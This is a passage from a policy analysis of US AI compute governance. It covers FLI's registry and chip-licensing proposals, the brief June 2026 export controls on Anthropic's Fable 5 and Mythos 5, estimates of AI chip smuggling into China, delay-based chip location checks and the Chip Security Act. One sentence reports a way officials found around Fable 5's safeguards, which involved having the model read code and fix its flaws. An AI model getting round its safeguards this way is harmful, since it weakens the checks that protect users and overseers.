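The registry would also take up companies' time and could expose their secrets. BIS expected at most 15 companies to exceed its own proposal's thresholds and estimated 5,000 hours of work a year in total. That is about 330 hours each if there were 15, a small burden for some of the world's richest companies. The law also required BIS to keep their answers confidential. FLI's version would take more work because chip sellers, cloud companies and their customers would all have to supply information, and FLI did not estimate how much. Still, cloud companies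 already record much of what a registry needs, such as the type of chip and hours of use, to bill their customers.

Keeping the information secret is the more serious difficulty. BIS called it "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on storing it, but FLI's five recommendations do not address storage. A foreign intelligence service would badly want a database that combined the location of every large American cluster with raw results from tests of models' biological-weapons abilities. BIS could reduce the danger by inspecting the raw results at the companies instead of collecting them.

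Whoever controls the off-switch has power over every business that depends on the chips. Ansari expects countries that import chips to reject a system that lets the US government disable their data centres, and warns that established AI companies or authoritarian governments could abuse central control over compute. One proposed remedy is to require several governments to approve certain actions, but nobody has worked out a detailed design.

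The technology is not ready either. In one design that Ansari reviews, thousands of tiny locks spread across a chip would each need regular signed permission to keep working. Ten thousand of them would take up less than 1% of an H100, so space is not the obstacle. But Ansari classes hardware off-switches as still needing research, and cites an estimate that on-chip controls of this kind would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. Registries and customer checks are much closer to use, and the case for them does not depend on an off-switch.

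### The end of the reporting rule and the March 2025 submission

President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order in January 2025, and BIS is not known to have issued a final version of the reporting rule. This left FLI's registry without the rule it was meant to strengthen. BIS's legal power to make the rule also came from the Defense Production Act, which lets the President demand information from industry for national defence. BIS had already sent AI companies a mandatory survey in January 2024. A later administration could try again without a new law.

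FLI's next submission went to the new White House in March 2025 and focused on keeping American technology from adversaries. Van Beek proposed export controls on a small class of frontier models, which he called "RESTRICT" models. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, or a similar expert body, would decide which models qualified. It would consider the views of the intelligence agencies and whether a model could enable catastrophic cyber attacks or help terrorists build biological weapons. Open-source models would not be exempt. According to the law firm Thompson Hine (2025), the AI Diffusion Rule, which was still in force at the time, controlled only certain closed-weight models. It therefore left out the freely downloadable models that concerned Van Beek most.

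Van Beek also wanted chips in large clusters running these models to need a continually renewed licence. The chips would contact authorised servers at regular intervals and shut down if a check failed or if they detected that they had left an approved area. He compared this to a dead-man's switch. In June 2024 FLI had asked for a way to switch chips off in an emergency, which someone would normally have to decide to use. Under Van Beek's plan, chips would stop unless they kept receiving approval, so a server failure could halt a law-abiding company's work. He did not say how large a cluster would have to be for the requirement to apply.

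### The June 2026 controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government applied export controls to two AI models, though not by the route FLI had proposed. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, an American AI company, to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model. The two models are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went to fewer customers.

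According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards that essentially involved asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. The company said this had revealed only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to problems with the release.

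Fortune (2026) reported that senior Anthropic executives, including co-founder Tom Brown, then met Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026). The German broadcaster DW reports that Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the restrictions.

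Michael Aaron Cody argues in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) that export controls work on chips because chips are physical and come from few producers, whereas a trained model is a file that can cross a border in seconds. He compares the order to the failed American attempt to restrict encryption software in the 1990s. Sherman agrees in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* (2026) that controls on digital goods have a much worse record than those on physical ones. The argument is strong for open models, since nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them, and it counts against FLI's hope of controlling such models after release. It applies less well to Fable 5, because Anthropic's customers used the model over the internet without receiving the weights, and the company could cut them off at once.

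The order's larger faults were its reliance on nationality and its focus on one company. It left OpenAI's GPT-5.5 available, which Cody notes had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in one of ten attempts. Foreign users could therefore get most of what the order denied them from other sources, while American security teams lost a useful tool. The order did give the government enough leverage to win promises from Anthropic, which may be the most that a control on a single company can achieve.

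FLI's proposals would have avoided some of this. Under the ENFORCE Act's definition, a model's safeguards do not affect whether it is covered, so officials could have assessed both versions before release without waiting for someone to bypass the safeguards. Van Beek's expert body would have applied the same criteria to OpenAI. Anthropic itself said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

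But neither proposal solves the problem that led Anthropic to shut the models down for everyone. US export rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreign engineer in California as an export, so a broader and more consistent system might have forced several companies to shut their models down too. Van Beek's chip tracking would not have helped either, because a chip can stay in an approved American data centre while someone abroad uses the model running on it.

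## Chip smuggling and whether location checks would work

In February 2024, Chaudhry and Klein argued for security features in chips partly because they expected smuggling to grow as BIS widened its controls. Smuggling did grow, but it is harder to say how much of the growth the controls caused and how much only reflects better detection.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, expected the same thing. Its paper *AI Chip Smuggling into China* described smuggling as limited but likely to increase if Chinese buyers tried harder. The policy analyst Gregory Allen later told the House science committee that no public evidence showed large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips before October 2023. His industry sources said large operations were running by early 2024. That summer, reporters at The Information interviewed people in eight smuggling networks, each of which had evidence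 of deals worth more than $100 million.

### How much smuggling there has been

The most thorough public estimate is in *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Epoch estimated with 90% confidence that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through the end of 2025. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, so a faster chip counts as more than one. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's AI computing power. It leaves out chips in other countries that Chinese companies rent.

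Every smuggled chip has to leave the legal supply chain and then find a buyer in China, so Epoch made an estimate from each end and blended the two:

- **Supply.** Epoch added up the allegations in indictments and news reports, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It lowered the total to allow for false claims and for chips that never reached China, then raised it to allow for smuggling that nobody had noticed. The median result was about 530,000.
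- **Resale.** Epoch multiplied the likely number of sellers in China by the likely sales of each, and added an allowance for chips that reach users without passing through such sellers. The median was about 700,000.

The allowance for unnoticed smuggling matters most, and it is close to a guess. Epoch assumed that investigators and journalists had found between 10% and 80% of the smuggled chips (a footnote gives 60% as the top of the range), with a median of about 25%. It based this partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may not resemble those for chip smuggling. The true total is four times the known one if a quarter of the chips have been found, but only a quarter larger if 80% have.

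Two cases make up about nine-tenths of the computing power in Epoch's list of allegations. The larger concerns servers made by Super Micro, a Californian company. Singh, Freifeld and Nellis of Reuters reported that in March 2026 the Justice Department charged three people, including the company's co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, with helping to smuggle at least $2.5 billion of American AI technology to China. Prosecutors filed the indictment in federal court in Manhattan on 17 March and unsealed it two days later, according to Nonpro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Super Micro is not a defendant and said it had cooperated with investigators.

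These are allegations. Epoch reads the $2.5 billion in the indictment as the value of the servers sold to an intermediary company. The indictment explicitly places only $510 million worth of them in China, all in April and May 2025, but it also alleges that most of the servers the intermediary ordered went there. Epoch therefore counted between half and all of the $2.5 billion.

The evidence in the other large case is weaker. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The rest are not necessarily in China, and Epoch's model allows for the possibility that none are.

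Trade records can help detect smuggling without relying on prosecutors or informants. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes a September 2026 comparison of Chinese and Malaysian trade figures for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Two countries' figures often disagree for innocent reasons, such as different ways of counting goods in transit, but a gap of more than $3 billion in servers alone is what large-scale smuggling would produce.

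Nvidia has also changed its public position. In 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reported that this was the first time he had acknowledged that chips were being smuggled to China.

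Huang did not accept that Nvidia was at fault. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought would divert them to China. He also said that he had not believed Megaspeed was doing so and that Nvidia was still investigating. His admission makes it hard to keep denying that smuggling happens, but it provides little evidence of how much occurs.

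### Growth or better detection

Epoch's median estimate of smuggled compute rises from 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025. Much of this threefold increase comes from smugglers moving to more powerful chips, since the estimated number of chips rose by only about two-thirds, from 169,000 to 280,000. The uncertainty ranges for the two years overlap a good deal.

Better detection could explain part of the rise. If investigators found a larger share of the trade in 2025 than in 2024, the known cases would grow even if smuggling stayed level. Epoch's resale figures can't settle this, because reporters published fewer counts of Chinese sellers in 2025. Epoch assumed 38 to 150 sellers for 2024 and 20 to 200 for 2025. The 2025 range is wider because Epoch didn't know whether the market had grown or shrunk.

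The longer comparison is more convincing because researchers were already looking for large-scale smuggling in late 2023, when the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, judged the volume to be fairly low. By June 2025, CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025) gave a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand smuggled chips for 2024 alone. Better detection probably doesn't explain the whole change since 2023, though it might explain a good part of the change between 2024 and 2025.

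The timing of the smuggling fits Chaudhry and Klein's forecast. Reports of large operations begin soon after the October 2023 rule. After Washington restricted the H20 in April 2025, more than $1 billion of smuggled chips reached China within about three months, according to the *Financial Times* investigation that Epoch cites. Epoch attributes part of the 2025 increase to tighter controls. But Chinese demand for AI chips was rising quickly anyway, and no one has a good estimate of how much smuggling narrower controls would have produced.

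### How a location check works

A location check measures how long a chip takes to send the signed reply described earlier. Suppose an American company has permission to sell a chip to a data centre in Singapore. A checking server in Singapore, often called a landmark, sends the chip a request and starts a clock.

A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply arrives after 6 milliseconds, the signal travelled at most 1,200 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 600 kilometres of the landmark. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds, even over a straight cable and with no time spent on the signature. Whatever the type of cable, the signal can't travel faster than light in a vacuum, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a 6-millisecond reply would still put the chip within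 900 kilometres.

Delay can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but never nearer. A fast reply is therefore strong evidence that the chip is close, as long as the key is still inside it. A slow reply proves little, because the chip could be in China or on a congested network in Singapore. No reply at all could mean that someone has smuggled the chip, switched it off for repairs or put it behind a strict firewall. The check is good at clearing honest customers, which leaves officials with fewer chips to ask about.

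The precision depends on where the landmarks are. A circle of 600 kilometres around Singapore also includes much of Malaysia, which doesn't matter if the aim is only to rule out China. In northern Vietnam, close to the Chinese border, a landmark would have to be much nearer the data centre. The method doesn't reveal the chip's exact position or the data it is processing.

There is some practical evidence that location checks work. Transformer describes a successful demonstration on H100 chips that used ordinary Google cloud servers as landmarks. Nvidia later announced Fleet Intelligence, a free monitoring tool, in December 2025. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs and uses network delay and other server data to assess whether they are where they should be. Martin (2026) reports in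 *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that Nvidia said on 30 November 2026 it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States (newer cloud companies that mostly rent out GPUs) to use the tool.

This is good evidence that location checks are feasible when customers cooperate, but weaker evidence that they catch smugglers, who have a strong incentive not to run the software. Coverage is also still modest compared with the more than 136,000 GPUs that Megaspeed alone reportedly imported.

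Location checks also don't prevent remote use. At the December hearing, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, complained that Chinese developers were using American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would make location checks a legal condition of export rather than a company's policy. Republican Senator Tom Cotton introduced the bill in May 2025. Republican Bill Huizenga and Democrat Bill Foster lead the House version. In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan also called for the government to explore location verification.

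The bill has changed several times, mostly in ways that answer complaints from industry:

- The Senate bill would give exporters 180 days to equip chips with location verification, according to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*. They would also have to tell the Commerce Department if they learned that someone had diverted a chip, tampered with it or moved it from its licensed location. Stronger "secondary" protections would follow later.
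- A House text of August 2025, published by the House Rules Committee (2025), allowed a year instead of 180 days. It also limited the requirement to technology that was "feasible and appropriate" when the law took effect.
- An amendment of June 2026 by Huizenga (2026) starts with a study. The Commerce Secretary would assess which mechanisms could reliably show that someone had diverted a chip, and develop incentives for the whole industry to adopt them.

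By November 2026 the draft let companies comply through data centre inspections, company statements or signals from the chips themselves, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), a summary of reporting by *MIT Technology Review*. This flexibility makes the Act easier to pass and obey, but it could take away most of the benefit, because inspections and company statements are close to what BIS already relies on. Of the three, only a chip's signed reply doesn't depend on someone's honesty or on an inspector being there at the right time.

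The bill advanced in 2026 without becoming law. The advocacy group FDD Action (2026) urged the House Foreign Affairs Committee to approve it at a meeting on 26 March. The committee approved it, and the Washington Examiner opinion piece *Pass the Chip Security Act* called on the rest of Congress to do the same. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news item on Senator Banks' website, reported that leaders planned to add the Act to the Senate's version of the annual defence bill.

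That bill moved slowly. By mid-October the House had passed its version of the defence bill, but the Senate's had only got through committee, according to Cooper and Burke (2026) in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*. In mid-November the Chip Security Act was still one of three chip bills being considered for inclusion in the defence bill. Tiahrt (2026) in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* urged Congress to pass the defence bill without additions that might harm the AI chip industry.

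### How the Act compares with FLI's proposals

The Act resembles the October 2024 comment in which FLI, with Chaudhry as the contact, asked for the same kind of check within one year. But FLI's plan covered large clusters inside the United States, whereas the Act deals with exports.

The Act is much narrower than FLI's June 2024 paper, in which FLI called for a way to disable chips remotely. Supporters of the Act stress that it involves no kill switch, and Transformer, whose publisher receives money from FLI, notes that neither the bill nor delay-based location checks require one. But a law that doesn't require kill switches could still allow them, and critics can reasonably ask what the later "secondary" protections would include. Foster gave them some cause for concern when he told *MIT Technology Review* that he plans a stricter bill in 2027, under which advanced GPUs would need a licence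 to operate, verified before a chip could connect. That would be much closer to the continually renewed licences that Van Beek proposed for FLI in March 2025.

### The case for and against mandatory checks

The physics of the check is sound, so its security depends on the key. James Petrie, a compute security expert at FLI, told Transformer that Nvidia's own documentation shows the necessary key is already embedded in its processors. Supporters can add that if every chip has its own key, a smuggler with 10,000 chips would have to defeat the protection on each one. But Nvidia's protections don't cover sophisticated physical attacks, which a government laboratory may well manage on some chips. Nobody has shown publicly whether it could do so cheaply for tens of thousands, the scale that matters for export controls.

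The cost of the checks themselves is the weakest objection. IAPS researchers estimated that a worldwide system would need 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. The higher figure is 0.5 per cent of the sales alleged in the Super Micro case. They also thought the firmware update might cost less than $1 million. These figures exclude the staff who would investigate failed checks and any sales that chipmakers lost, either of which could cost far more than the servers.

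Opponents have a better argument about deadlines. Major changes to a chip's design usually take two or three years, so a 180-day deadline would be impossible to meet if the law required new hardware. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But IAPS estimated that an update to existing chips could take as little as six months. Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this", though they put nothing in writing and Nvidia did not respond when *MIT Technology Review* asked about it. Since Nvidia now requires some foreign customers to run a location tool, a year seems reasonable for basic checks, though tamper-resistant hardware would need longer.

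The most serious commercial worry is that foreign buyers will distrust chips that report to Washington and turn to Huawei or another supplier. Other governments may start to share China's suspicion of Nvidia's chips. Supporters answer that location checks could make sales easier. The findings in the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), an early rewrite of the bill, suggest that the checks could allow more flexible controls and larger, faster shipments to partner countries. According to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*, a group of companies wrote to dispute the claim that the bill would hurt American sales abroad.

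Washington will determine whether that bargain holds. Malaysia would have good reason to accept location checks in place of stricter limits on what it could buy, but much less reason to accept them on top of those limits. None of the requirements above would oblige BIS to relax anything in return. Nvidia's new rule for neoclouds should provide some evidence of how buyers react to monitoring, though they may accept it more readily from their supplier than from a foreign government.

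BIS would also have to act on the results, and Transformer describes it as extremely short of resources. A checking system could easily produce more false alarms than it could handle. Suppose the system checked 500,000 exported chips every week and 1% of the legitimately held ones failed to respond in time. BIS would receive about 5,000 false alerts a week. It would need to ignore isolated failures and look for large groups of chips that stop responding together.

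The known cases suggest that most of the diverted computing power is in such groups. Epoch attributes about 80,000 chips to the Super Micro case and 50,000 to Megaspeed. The list may exaggerate the share of large cases, because they are easier to find by ordinary means, but a system that caught only the largest diversions would still be valuable. BIS can also use an alert without winning a prosecution. According to Epoch, it had put a hold on Super Micro's shipments to the intermediary long before prosecutors made their charges public.

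The Senate also passed a bill in May 2026 to reward and protect whistleblowers who report export violations, according to Congress Docket's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2025). Tips could help BIS decide which failed checks to pursue first, but they would also add to its work. Without more investigators, location checks would probably deter careless smugglers and stop some repeat orders, but do little to recover chips already in China. The August 2025 text requires the security feature before a chip is exported or changes hands abroad, and the owner of a smuggled chip is unlikely to install an update that reports its location.
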